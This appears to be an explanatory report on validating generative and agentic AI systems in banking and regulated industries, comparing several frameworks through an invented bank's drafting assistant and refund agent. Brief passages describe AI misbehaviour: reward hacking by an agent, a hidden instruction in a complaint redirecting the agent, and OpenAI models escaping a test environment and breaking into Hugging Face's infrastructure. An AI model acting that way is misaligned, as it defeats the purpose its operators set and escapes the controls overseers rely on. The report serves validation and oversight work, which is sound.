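# Validating Generative and Agentic AI Systems Across Their Lifecycle

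## Generative and agentic systems, and what it means to validate them

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that it performs acceptably for the use its owner intends. Validation starts before release and continues for as long as the system runs, because the system, its users and its data keep changing. Banks have validated the statistical models behind lending and trading for decades. They and other organisations now also have to validate generative systems that write prose and agentic systems that take actions such as moving money.

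A *generative AI system* produces text or other content in response to an input and takes no action itself. An *agentic AI system*, or agent, pursues a goal over several steps by planning, calling other programs and acting on them. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), an agent can act without a person stepping in each time. The two kinds of system differ in *autonomy*, meaning how much a system can decide and do before a person approves it. Autonomy comes in degrees, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system. Many systems fall between the two kinds, and one way of testing may not suit them all.

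### One complaint, two systems

In this invented example, a bank receives 2,000 complaints a week and has two versions of a system for handling them. The *drafting assistant* writes a reply that staff check and send, while the *refund agent* deals with the complaint itself and can pay refunds of up to £200.

A customer complains that the bank charged her the same £35 overdraft fee twice. In the drafting assistant, ordinary software first assembles a *prompt*, the text that goes into the language model. It contains the bank's instructions, the customer's complaint and the bank's policy on fees, which the software has fetched from a document store (*retrieval*). The language model then computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the letter is complete. A member of staff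 reads the letter and either corrects and sends it or discards it, in which case it has no effect on the customer.

The refund agent can have the same language model inside it. The difference lies in the program around the model, which runs it in a loop and gives it access to tools. When the model's text takes the form of a *tool call*, a request to another program such as a database, the surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The £35 complaint might go like this:

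1. The agent reads the complaint and produces a plan.
2. It queries the customer's account and gets back two identical fees on the same day.
3. It retrieves the policy on fees.
4. It searches earlier complaints, in case the bank has already refunded this one.
5. It settles on a refund of £35.
6. It sends the payment system an order for £35.
7. It queries the account again to confirm that the money has arrived.
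8. It writes to the customer.

The agent takes eight steps on average, and more for a messy complaint. The full sequence of steps, including plans, retrievals and tool calls, is the agent's *trajectory*. If the agent opens the wrong customer's account in step 2, the money goes to the wrong person even if every later step is correct.

A system's *output* is what it produces, and the *outcome* is what then changes in the world. The drafting assistant has a person between the two, but the refund agent does not. At 2,000 complaints a week, the agent takes about 16,000 steps, and it would pay out £400,000 a week if it gave the maximum refund for every complaint.

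### Verification, validation and assurance

Verifying a system means checking it against its specification. The definition of *verification* in NIST's online glossary, taken from the quality standard ISO 9000:2015, requires objective evidence "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The refund agent's specification caps refunds at £200, so a developer can verify the cap by ordering a refund of £201 and checking that the payment fails.

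Validation checks whether a system does the job it is meant to do. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework takes its definition from the same ISO standard, and the wording differs from that of verification only in specifying requirements "for a specific intended use or application". A system can pass verification and fail validation. The refund agent would do this if it always respected the cap but paid £200 to anyone who sounded angry enough.

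*Assurance* is the wider work of using validation, controls and monitoring to give other people grounds for confidence that they can check. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Communication is necessary because customers and regulators cannot check validation results that stay within the team that produced them.

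Developers do most of the verification. An independent validator, often a separate team in the same bank, does the validation. An outside assurer, a firm that neither built nor runs the system, examines the evidence for people who have to rely on it. These roles are less distinct in practice. The department also counts developers and deployers among those who carry out assurance, and specialist third parties were a fairly small part of the more than 524 companies it estimated were in the UK market.

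### How banks validated predictive models

For fifteen years US banks took their validation method from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that came with it.

For these purposes, a model was a method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could include expert judgement, but the output had to be a number. The standard example is a credit scorecard, which uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that they will default.

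The guiding principle was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model well enough to find its faults and have enough influence to get them fixed. Validators generally had no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the testing, but an independent party then had to review that work critically and run additional checks.

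Their work had three parts. One was to judge whether the model was conceptually sound by reviewing its theory, data and choice of variables. A standard tool was *sensitivity analysis*, which meant changing an input slightly and checking whether the output moved about as much as it should. If a 1% rise in an applicant's income doubles her probability of default, something is wrong with the model.

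Validators also monitored the model in use. They checked that its data were still accurate and its code intact, and compared its results with those of other models. They counted *overrides*, the cases where staff used their own judgement instead of the model's output. The Federal Reserve and the OCC held that a high override rate was often a sign that the model needed revision.

The remaining part was outcomes analysis, which compared the model's estimates with what then happened. Its best-known form is *back-testing*, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. For example, a trading desk's model might estimate that the desk will lose more than $1 million on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, the validator would expect roughly two or three losses of that size, and would report twelve as a finding.

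Banks had to review every model at least once a year and validate material changes. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or was to use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them.

### Where the old method runs out

In the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said that this framework was in many cases the standard for banks' use of AI, although it predated generative AI, and that this created a great deal of uncertainty. On a strict reading, the drafting assistant was not a model, because a letter is not a quantitative estimate. The 2011 text addressed such tools only in a footnote, which said that more qualitative approaches also needed a rigorous control process.

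The scope could have been stretched. The trouble is with the techniques.

A scorecard gives the same applicant the same score every time. Sensitivity analysis depends on this, because any change in the output must then come from the change in input. The drafting assistant picks its words partly at random, so the same complaint can produce an apology on Monday and a request for more documents on Tuesday. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on how risk spreads through agentic systems, notes that an agent may also take different sequences of actions from identical prompts. Developers can remove much of this variation by setting a model to always choose the most probable word, but a customer who words the same complaint slightly differently can still get a different answer.

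The old method also relied on the bank knowing what the model was. Validators could point to a body of code that only approved people could change, with a log of every change. According to *Recursive Governance*, an agent's effective computation includes the documents it retrieves, the interfaces of its tools, the logic that links its steps and the random sampling, as well as the language model. If another department rewrites the policy on fees, the refund agent can start behaving differently even though nobody has changed the model. The supplier may also replace the language model with a newer one.

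The paper also describes validation under the traditional approach as a point-in-time exercise. That may describe what many banks did, but not quite the 2011 text, which called for monitoring from the first day of use and also covered bought-in models. The weakness of the traditional approach is more its pace. An annual review suits a scorecard that seldom changes but looks slow for a system whose supplier can alter it at any time. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC accepted in its November 2026 framework for examiners that point-in-time validation may be insufficient for such systems.

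Back-testing works on a scorecard because each borrower eventually defaults or doesn't. A reply to a complaint has no such outcome to check it against. Two good replies may share almost no wording, and a courteous, fluent reply can be wrong about the fee. Someone has to define what counts as a correct reply before anyone can measure how often the drafting assistant writes one. For the refund agent, an accountant can check whether £35 was the correct sum, but whether the agent should have passed the complaint to a person is a matter of judgement.

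The scorecard also only produced an estimate, and a loan officer or a separate rule made the decision. The 2011 definition of *model risk* reflects this, since it covers harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. The refund agent's output is itself the decision. When staff correct the drafting assistant's letters, the bank can count those corrections as overrides, one of the old sources of evidence. It has no overrides to count for the refund agent, because nobody corrects the agent before it pays.

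*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) goes further and argues that analysts of agentic AI generally cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance. For a scorecard, they more or less could by trying the extreme values of each variable. A complaint can contain anything a customer types, and it passes through eight steps that each depend on the one before. The paper's general claim may be too strong, because a short list of tools and a £200 cap limit what the refund agent can get wrong, but a list of extreme inputs is no longer an adequate test plan.

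Much of the 2011 approach still applies to generative and agentic systems. Independent challenge makes as much sense for an agent as for a scorecard, and so does the principle of testing the highest-stakes models most rigorously.

### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a new text, issued as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. In two sentences of the OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them: "As such, they are not within the scope of this guidance."

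The full text of the guidance, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), contains a qualification that the bulletin omits. Under a footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for tools the guidance does not cover. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that generative and agentic systems are not exempt from the general expectations for managing risk in a bank. The agencies gave novelty as their reason for leaving these systems out of the guidance and did not claim that their risk was low.

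The guidance also eases expectations for the models that remain in scope, including AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Its new definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most rule-based software. It also drops the annual review. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say they will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. The guidance still includes conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge.

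For generative and agentic AI, the agencies announced only that they planned to ask banks for information. But by June, examiners were already asking about guardrails (rules or filters that block what a system may take in, produce or do), human oversight and "kill switches", according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The same sources said that supervisors were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, which seems somewhat inconsistent with what the agencies had written in April.

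The invented bank pays in pounds and would answer to other supervisors, but it too must work out for itself how to validate both of its systems. Published frameworks divide that work in different ways, one of them into six components. Put simply, the work is a *validation cycle* in which the bank checks what goes into the system, tests how the system behaves, evaluates its outputs and their outcomes, has people review what they can still reject, and monitors the system in use. When testing, review or monitoring reveals a fault, the bank corrects it (*remediation*) and tests the system again.

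## How published frameworks divide the work

The accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton proposed the six-component framework for financial institutions. The firm reports no trial of it, so it is unclear how many faults the components would catch or miss. The framework is still a good place to start because Grant Thornton takes a clear position on whether one workflow can serve both generative and agentic systems.

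### Six components in order

*Data quality and safety* comes first and covers the whole prompt, including any earlier messages from the customer. The bank checks that the prompt is complete and relevant, contains no prohibited content, and requests nothing outside the system's scope. For example, a complaint fails if it lacks an account number or asks for another customer's balance. Inputs that pass go on to testing.

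*Behavioural testing* then checks how the system performs under stress. Testers leave out information, supply contradictory evidence, repeat the same case many times or try to persuade the system to break its rules. They then list the recurring weaknesses they find. If the drafting assistant misquotes the fee policy once in 100 runs, that may be an isolated error, but 30 times in 100 is a recurring weakness. Grant Thornton notes that the stress conditions do not themselves define a pass or a fail, and it suggests no figures, so each bank has to set its own pass mark.

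In *output evaluation*, graders grade each output on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, completeness and tone. They also score editing effort, which is how much correction a text needs before use. Software handles the mechanical checks, such as whether the retrieved documents support each claim in a letter. People judge whether the reasoning is clear and the tone suits the reader. For an agent, graders also assess whether its proposed actions are safe and correct.

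Only some graded outputs go on to *human-in-the-loop* review, in which an expert accepts, corrects or rejects them. An output qualifies if it could have a material impact, is sensitive for regulators, crosses a risk threshold the bank set beforehand, or is still ambiguous after the automated checks. Under this rule, most of the drafting assistant's 2,000 letters a week would probably need no review, but the invented bank's staff read every letter.

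*Continuous monitoring* measures how the system behaves in real use, for example how often it makes unsupported claims or refuses to answer. The bank compares these rates with ranges it set in advance and classes them as acceptable behaviour, emerging concern or unacceptable deviation. It repeats the comparison at fixed intervals and after any material change to the prompts, the model, the retrieval settings or the system's autonomy. The result is either continued confidence in the original validation or an alert.

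Findings from all these components inform *remediation*. Grant Thornton pairs each kind of fault with a correction. If the system invents facts, the bank refines the prompt. If retrieval fails, the bank changes how its software splits documents into passages and scores them. If an agent misuses a tool, the bank reduces the agent's permissions or limits the number of steps it can take.

To close a finding, the bank has to correct the fault and validate again to show that it no longer recurs beyond a defined threshold. A manager's signature is not enough. The rule is demanding but sensible, because a reworded prompt can fix the one complaint that exposed a fault and leave the same fault in place for many others.

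### What changes for an agent

Grant Thornton says that validators can treat generative AI as "the zero autonomy baseline", to which an agent adds decisions and actions. It also says that "all framework components apply to both Generative and Agentic AI systems", with behavioural testing "applied more stringently" to a system that has autonomy or uses tools.

Both claims rest on a list of risks. Five affect any system that contains a language model: invented facts, faulty reasoning, contradictory answers, behaviour that shifts over time, and users who trust fluent text too much. Agents add seven more. An agent can plan a pointless or unsafe step, take steps in the wrong order, misuse a tool, fetch the wrong source or exceed its permitted autonomy. It can also corrupt information it carries between steps, such as a customer's account number, or leave no record that would let anyone reconstruct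 what it did.

Grant Thornton sorts behavioural tests into four groups and adds groups as a system's autonomy and risk increase:

- Core tests apply to every system. Testers check that its reasoning follows from the evidence, that it gives stable answers over repeated runs, and that it refuses safely when a request is incomplete or out of scope.
- Retrieval tests apply to any system that fetches documents. Testers check that it picks the right sources, cites them faithfully and does so consistently.
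- Agentic tests cover the choice and use of tools, the routes by which work passes between components or up to a person, and invented or irrelevant steps in plans.
- Strengthening tests are for systems with higher risk or a capacity for autonomy. They include deliberate attacks, checks against regulation, and attempts to extract confidential information under pressure.

The drafting assistant would get the core and retrieval tests, and perhaps the strengthening tests if the bank considered it risky enough. The refund agent would get all four groups of tests.

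Grant Thornton counts retrieval among the risks specific to agents, yet it rightly prescribes retrieval tests for any system that fetches documents, including the drafting assistant. It also lists untraceable actions as a risk for agents, but none of the four groups contains a test for them. A bank that ran only the listed tests could therefore release a refund agent without checking that the bank can reconstruct why the agent paid someone.

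The claim about one workflow is less exact than it sounds, mainly because other components change besides behavioural testing. By Grant Thornton's own account, agentic systems also need a check on actions in output evaluation, a check for unstable planning in monitoring, and corrections such as step limits in remediation.

The word "proposed" in the check on actions also implies that someone can assess an action before the agent carries it out. The refund agent pays refunds without proposing them to anyone first.

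### Singapore's separate documents

Singapore has published separate guidance for generative and agentic systems. In January 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, released version 1.0 of its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines. The kit covers applications that use a large language model (LLM) to produce text, such as tools that answer questions or summarise documents, so it would cover the drafting assistant. IMDA lists agentic AI under future work, as one of the more capable kinds of system that bring new concerns.

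The work has three steps. A company first decides which risks matter for its application, how much testing they need, and what score will be the passing threshold for each test. It then runs the tests. Finally, it compares the results with the thresholds and decides what to fix. Setting the thresholds before testing is important because a team that sees a score first will be tempted to choose a threshold just below it.

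IMDA concentrates on five risks:

- inaccurate or invented statements
- biased decisions
- undesirable content, such as abuse
- leaks of sensitive data
- vulnerability to *adversarial prompts*, which are inputs designed to override an application's safeguards

For each risk, testers can work at two levels. In *output testing*, they check only what the application produces. In *component testing*, they examine its parts to find the cause of a bad result. If the drafting assistant quotes last year's overdraft fee, output testing reveals the mistake, and component testing shows whether the software retrieved an old policy or the language model took the wrong fee from the current one. The bank needs to know which, because rewriting the prompt will not remove an old policy from the document store.

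The guidelines also include tests for excessive caution. An assistant that refuses to discuss any account won't leak a customer's data, but it is useless for answering complaints.

IMDA sets no universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than one that answers general enquiries. For some risks it recommends *benchmarks*, ready-made sets of test cases with a scoring method, although several were still in development in January. It recommends none for bias or data leakage, because those risks depend too much on what an application decides and which data it can access. The bank would have to write its own tests, such as submitting the same complaint under different customers' names and comparing the replies.

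The Starter Kit mainly covers testing before release, although IMDA calls monitoring after release essential. It is meant to supplement ordinary software testing.

Before writing the guidelines, IMDA ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot with the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains an open-source testing toolkit. More than 30 companies from a range of sectors ran real-world tests in the pilot, and more than 60 gave feedback in a later public consultation. The guidelines draw on more practical experience than Grant Thornton's proposal. But the pilot supplied material for the Starter Kit and did not test the finished version, so it cannot show that companies that follow the three steps release safer applications.

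Singapore Legal Advice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* reports that Singapore's government launched the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, as a set of guidelines that builds on a more general framework from 2020. IMDA updated it on 20 May after feedback from industry, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The update added case studies and good practice on systems with several agents, agents from outside suppliers, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. The framework has four core dimensions, and the first is to assess the risks and set bounds on them. The refund agent's £200 cap is one such bound.

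This division supports only limited conclusions, because the two documents differ in purpose as well as in the systems they cover. One is a testing manual and the other is guidance on governance. IMDA also plans to expand the Starter Kit in stages, and it could later bring agents into the same three steps or find that they do not fit.

### One framework for the whole of UK government

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework from the UK government's testers, by contrast covers everything from simple rule-based software to agents in one document. It draws on a workshop of the Cross-Government Testing Community. Departments and other public bodies can adapt it as they see fit, and its introduction describes it as neither a checklist nor a rigid standard.

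The framework divides a project into seven phases: planning, data preparation, model training, validation, operational readiness, deployment and monitoring. A grid shows in which phases a team should consider each of 21 qualities, such as fairness, security and reliability. The framework also separates *testing*, which examines the whole system including its data flows and connections, from *evaluation*, which examines the model inside it. For the refund agent, testing would cover a payment order that fails to reach the payment system, while evaluation would cover a wrong decision about who deserves a refund.

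Testers focus on different things depending on the type of system. For rule-based software, they verify that every rule is correct and complete. For predictive models, they examine the data, accuracy and any bias. For generative systems, they check factual accuracy and look for harmful content and unpredictable behaviour. For agents, they examine whether autonomous behaviour is safe, how the agent handles unfamiliar situations and whether a person can override it in practice.

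They also look for *reward hacking*, in which a system achieves its goal as stated but defeats the purpose. If the bank told the refund agent to keep open complaints to a minimum, the agent could do so by paying everyone who complained.

Autonomy is one of the 21 qualities. Testers push a system beyond the conditions its designers planned for and check that it hands over to a person when it should. They also observe what it does when it runs unattended for a long time, which is useful because an agent that handles 50 complaints correctly may still go wrong when left alone for a weekend.

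*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* puts agents through the same phases as other systems but adds extra work in more than one of them. Monitoring and periodic re-validation are "crucial" for agents because interactions can change how they behave. But because the framework is flexible, two departments could both follow it, test similar agents quite differently, and have little basis for comparing the results.

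The phases also start earlier than Grant Thornton's components. In the planning phase, a department identifies the risks, which determine how thoroughly it tests, and sets performance targets. IMDA begins similarly. Grant Thornton starts with the inputs, and none of its six components is a step for recording what the system is for and how much harm it could do.

### What the FCA expects of firms

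The invented bank would have to satisfy the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. On 24 November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Its central demand, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, is that firms must demonstrate that they understand their systems, how autonomous those systems are, what risks they create, and which controls can manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations".

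The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent. Firms must also consider whether their own and their partners' platforms are resilient. The existing Consumer Duty rules require them to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

Some of the expectations concern customers' own agents. The woman with the duplicate £35 fee might have an AI assistant that writes her complaint and negotiates with the refund agent. The FCA would expect the bank to work out how to recognise her assistant, what she has consented to, what the assistant has permission to do, and how she can get help if something goes wrong.

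Forms of consent include approving each transaction and letting an agent act within preset limits, according to the regulator's separate guidance for consumers, as reported in Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The bank has the same choice with its own agent, and the £200 cap is a preset limit.

All of this sets out what a bank must be able to show, but the bank chooses the tests. The page adds no new rules, but the duties it is based on are binding, and the regulator can fine or prosecute firms that breach them.

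The FCA's position on whether agents need separate treatment is mixed. In October it published examples of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the good examples apply to machine learning, generative AI and agentic AI alike. The poor examples included firms that failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

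The Paypers also reports that the regulator believes agentic systems require "continuous, conditional assurance", which presumably means that approval lasts only while certain conditions hold. The regulator plans a separate framework for agentic finance that will cover how agents identify themselves, what authority people delegate to them, who is accountable and how transactions take place.

### Medicines manufacturing and the option of saying no

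European medicines regulators have considered a third approach, which is to keep generative models out of some uses however well a company tests them. Annex 22 is a planned addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines. The July 2025 draft of *Annex 22*, hosted by the inspectors' cooperation scheme PIC/S, covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input.

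Under that draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They may use these models elsewhere if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

The draft separates systems by whether they involve randomness, regardless of how autonomous they are. If letters to bank customers counted as critical, it would exclude both the drafting assistant and the refund agent. Setting the model to always choose the most probable word would not change this, because the exclusion explicitly covers large language models.

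The draft excludes generative models from critical uses, but the final version might allow them. *Good manufacturing practice*, a European Medicines Agency (EMA) notice about a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, reports that responses to a 2025 consultation suggested support for possibly allowing such models. The agency was still weighing those responses, and it asked experts how reliably guardrails can contain invented data and whether for some critical decisions "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". Minutes of a June meeting from EMA (2026) put publication of the final version in early 2027.

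Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that lifting the ban would make little difference because language models conflict with the draft's other requirements. For example, the draft requires proof that the test data was not used to train the model. A company that buys a language model usually does not know what text the supplier trained it on, so it cannot prove this. The bank would have the same problem if it tested the drafting assistant on published complaints.

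PIC/S's draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer must first know how well that process performs. This requirement would suit the bank well. It would have to measure how often staff get refunds wrong before deciding how many errors to tolerate from the refund agent.

The frameworks compare as follows, together with the one that the OCC wrote for US bank examiners in November 2026.

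| Framework | Legal status | Steps covered | Workflow for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Thornton | Consultancy's proposal | Input checks, behavioural testing, output evaluation, human review, monitoring, remediation | Same, with stricter behavioural testing |
| IMDA's Starter Kit | Voluntary guidelines | Choice of risks and thresholds, testing before release, analysis of results | Not yet covered |
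| Singapore's agentic framework | Voluntary guidelines | Governance, starting with assessing and bounding risks | Separate document |
| *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* | Adaptable guidance for UK public bodies | Seven phases from planning to monitoring | Extended |
| FCA | Regulator's expectations, based on binding duties | Understanding of the system, controls, accountability; choice of tests left to firms | Shared good practice, with a separate framework planned |
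| PIC/S's Annex 22 | Draft, not in force | Intended use, acceptance criteria, test data, testing, operation | None for agents; generative models barred from critical uses |
| OCC's framework | Supervisory framework for examiners | Examiners' review of banks' AI, including validation over time | Same document as other AI |

### One workflow or two

Whether one workflow is enough depends partly on what counts as the same workflow. It is more useful to require the same steps in the same order than only the same six headings, which almost any system would fit. A validator who has finished with the drafting assistant can then use the same workflow for the refund agent if she only needs to add tests within the existing steps. If she has to add, drop or reorder steps, the agent needs its own workflow.

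The first argument for one workflow is that both systems contain a language model. If the model generates a false refund policy, the drafting assistant puts it in a letter and the refund agent pays refunds based on it, so the bank has to test both systems for made-up facts.

Autonomy also tends to grow gradually. The bank might let the drafting assistant look up account balances this year and send simple letters by itself next year. With two workflows, someone has to decide when the assistant has become an agent, and a team in a hurry has an incentive to delay that decision. A single workflow avoids this problem because each new capability just adds tests. This growth is a practical concern for regulators too. Business Quarter points out that a product that at first only presents financial information can later gain functions that require authorisation.

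The case for two workflows is that the validator examines different things in each. She can take her time grading a letter, but some of an agent's steps take effect as soon as it performs them. She cannot safely test the refund agent on real accounts, so the bank has to build a simulated payment system with invented customers, which it did not need for the drafting assistant.

The order of events is also different. The agent pays the refund in step 6 and writes to the customer in step 8, so the letter can only be evaluated after the money has been paid.

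A single workflow can still cover the agent if the bank treats the payment order in step 6 like any other output and holds it for evaluation and review. But an agent that waits for approval before every payment loses much of its autonomy and becomes something like an assistant.

A bank that runs both systems could test the two positions, because they lead to different expectations at every step of the validation cycle. One workflow is enough for the input checks if the agent only gives them more material to screen, but not if the checks run before the agent starts and miss what it fetches itself in steps 2 to 4.

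Supporters of a single workflow and sceptics would disagree about how far behavioural test results carry over. If the language model passes the core tests in the drafting assistant, supporters would expect it to do about as well inside the agent, with the extra tests finding only faults in planning and tool use. Sceptics would expect the earlier results to be a poor guide, because a small misreading that spoils one sentence of a letter could send the agent to the wrong account in step 2, and six more steps would build on the mistake.

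Evaluating outputs and outcomes allows a cleaner comparison. One group of graders could see only the refund and the letter, while another saw the whole trajectory. If both groups found nearly the same serious faults, that would favour a single workflow. But suppose the agent skips step 4, the search for an earlier refund, in a case where there isn't one. The refund and the letter are correct, and only the graders who saw the whole trajectory can tell that the agent will eventually pay someone twice.

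For human review, the one-workflow position holds only if reviewers can stop the worst errors after output evaluation, where Grant Thornton places them. If reviewers must step in before particular tool calls to stop those errors, the agent needs a different order of steps.

The drafting assistant's monitoring measures, with a few added for planning, may give enough warning for both systems. But the refund agent could pay out up to £400,000 in a week, so checking the measures weekly might be far too late. The bank would then need a way to stop the agent mid-run, a control with no real equivalent for an assistant that only writes drafts.

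Under Grant Thornton's rule for remediation, a finding is closed once the fault no longer recurs. That is enough for a faulty letter that staff threw away. But if the refund agent has wrongly paid 40 customers £35 each, a corrected prompt may pass re-validation before the bank has recovered the £1,400. Supporters of two workflows would make recovering the money a separate step, while supporters of a single workflow would consider it ordinary banking.

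## Deciding how much testing a system needs

Whether it uses one workflow or two, the bank has to decide how thoroughly to test each system before testing starts. Testing takes money and staff time, so a system that could do serious harm should get more testing. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed method for deciding how much testing an agent needs, as part of a framework for agents that help plan and run clinical trials. The team works at the drug maker AstraZeneca, the clinical-research company IQVIA, the chip maker NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine.

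### Writing down the context of use

The work starts with a *context of use*, a written statement of who uses the system, for what, with which data, and what it must not do. In VITAL the statement also covers the systems it connects to, the decisions it influences, the points at which it must hand over to a person (*escalation points*), and any assumptions about human oversight. For the bank's two systems, it might look like this:

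| | Drafting assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Draft replies to complaints | Resolve complaints, with a refund where policy allows |
| Users | Complaints staff | Customers who complain; staff who take over difficult cases |
| Permitted data | The complaint and the fee policy | The same, plus the customer's account and earlier complaints |
| Permitted actions | Produce a draft | Read the account, refund up to £200 to it, write to the customer |
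| Prohibited actions | Send a letter; promise a refund that policy rules out | Pay any other account; split a large refund into smaller ones; change customer details |
| Escalation points | No relevant policy; threat of legal action | Claim above £200; account contradicts the complaint |
| Oversight assumed | Staff read every letter before sending it | Nobody approves a refund before payment |

Each entry should be specific enough to test. A tester can check the ban on splitting refunds by submitting a £300 claim and seeing whether the agent pays £150 twice, but "Treat customers fairly" is too vague to check. Nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do, so it is safest to prohibit any action the statement does not permit.

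Under the OCC's November 2026 framework, US bank examiners may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). For example, if the refund agent corrected a misspelt address, the correction might please the customer, but it would also show that the bank's limits on the agent don't work.

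### Scoring risk before counting controls

The permitted actions in the table describe the agent's *nominal autonomy*. Burugupalli and colleagues base their risk score on *effective autonomy* instead, which is what an agent could reach through its tools, credentials and connections if a control failed.

The two can differ widely. The refund agent has to read accounts, and the IT department might give it the login that complaints staff use, which can also change a customer's address. The context of use still prohibits that change, but someone who hides an instruction in a complaint might get the agent to make it anyway. To work out effective autonomy, the bank has to list every login the agent holds and every system it can connect to, then consider what the agent could do with them if it ignored its instructions.

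During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, reached the open internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that a closed test environment and instructions to the model can both fail, and that validators need to show that these controls work.

For the same reason, the bank scores risk before it counts human review or any other control, even though it would never run the agent without controls. The score determines how thoroughly the bank tests, and the controls are among the things it has to test. If the bank gave an agent a low score because every payment needs staff approval, it would test lightly and might never discover that staff approve almost everything. Once the bank has evidence that its controls work, it can assess the *residual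 risk*, the risk that remains with them in place.

### How VITAL works

VITAL stands for Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence. Its developers reviewed 113 sources, 72 of them peer-reviewed, and compared seven groups of regulations and standards. They found fairly strong coverage of intended use and risk classification, but weaker coverage of how to restrict an agent or reconstruct its steps. Between January and March 2026, they also interviewed 18 experts, who thought checking outputs alone was not enough and that oversight should increase with risk.

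This research is a reasonable basis for choosing what to assess, but the numbers in the score do not come from it. The experts all came from drug development, related health and research services, or AI computing. Autonomy influences the score more than anything else, but only five of the 113 sources dealt with its limits and with approval gates, the points where an agent must wait for permission.

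The framework has four layers:

1. *Frame* the context and risk. This layer produces the context of use and the risk score.
2. *Establish* eight kinds of control before testing, including minimal tool permissions, supplier management and logs that let a reviewer reconstruct what the agent did.
3. *Validate* behaviour in five areas: planning, tool use, retrieval, coordination between agents, and interaction with people.
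4. *Document* the results in ten categories of evidence, in as much detail as the risk justifies.

The risk score starts with a base risk, A, which depends on the system's position on a ten-level scale of autonomy. If a system falls between two levels, the assessor can use a half-step, such as 5.5.

| Level | What the system does | Example from clinical trials |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Retrieves information | Search the text of a trial plan |
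| A2 | Summarises without judging | Extract the schedule of patient visits |
| A3 | Points out patterns without recommending anything | Show that a trial involves many procedures |
| A4 | Applies fixed rules | Sort trials by feasibility, using set thresholds |
| A5 | Recommends, and a person decides | Rank possible measures of a drug's effect |
| A6 | Recommends, taking changing circumstances into account | Rank hospitals by staffing and competing trials |
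| A7 | Carries out pre-approved actions within limits | Send follow-up messages to hospitals |
| A8 | Plans and carries out steps towards a goal | Work through open inspection findings until they are closed |
| A9 | Balances competing goals | Trade off cost, speed and risk |
| A10 | Changes its own decision rules over time | Update its own scoring method |

The assessor then multiplies the base risk by three numbers to get the overall score, R:

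R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

| Multiplier | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to reverse | Partially reversible | Difficult to reverse | – |
| Transparency | Transparent | Partly explainable | Hard to explain or contest | – |
| Patient impact | None plausible | Indirect | Affects patients' eligibility | Direct care or safety-critical action |

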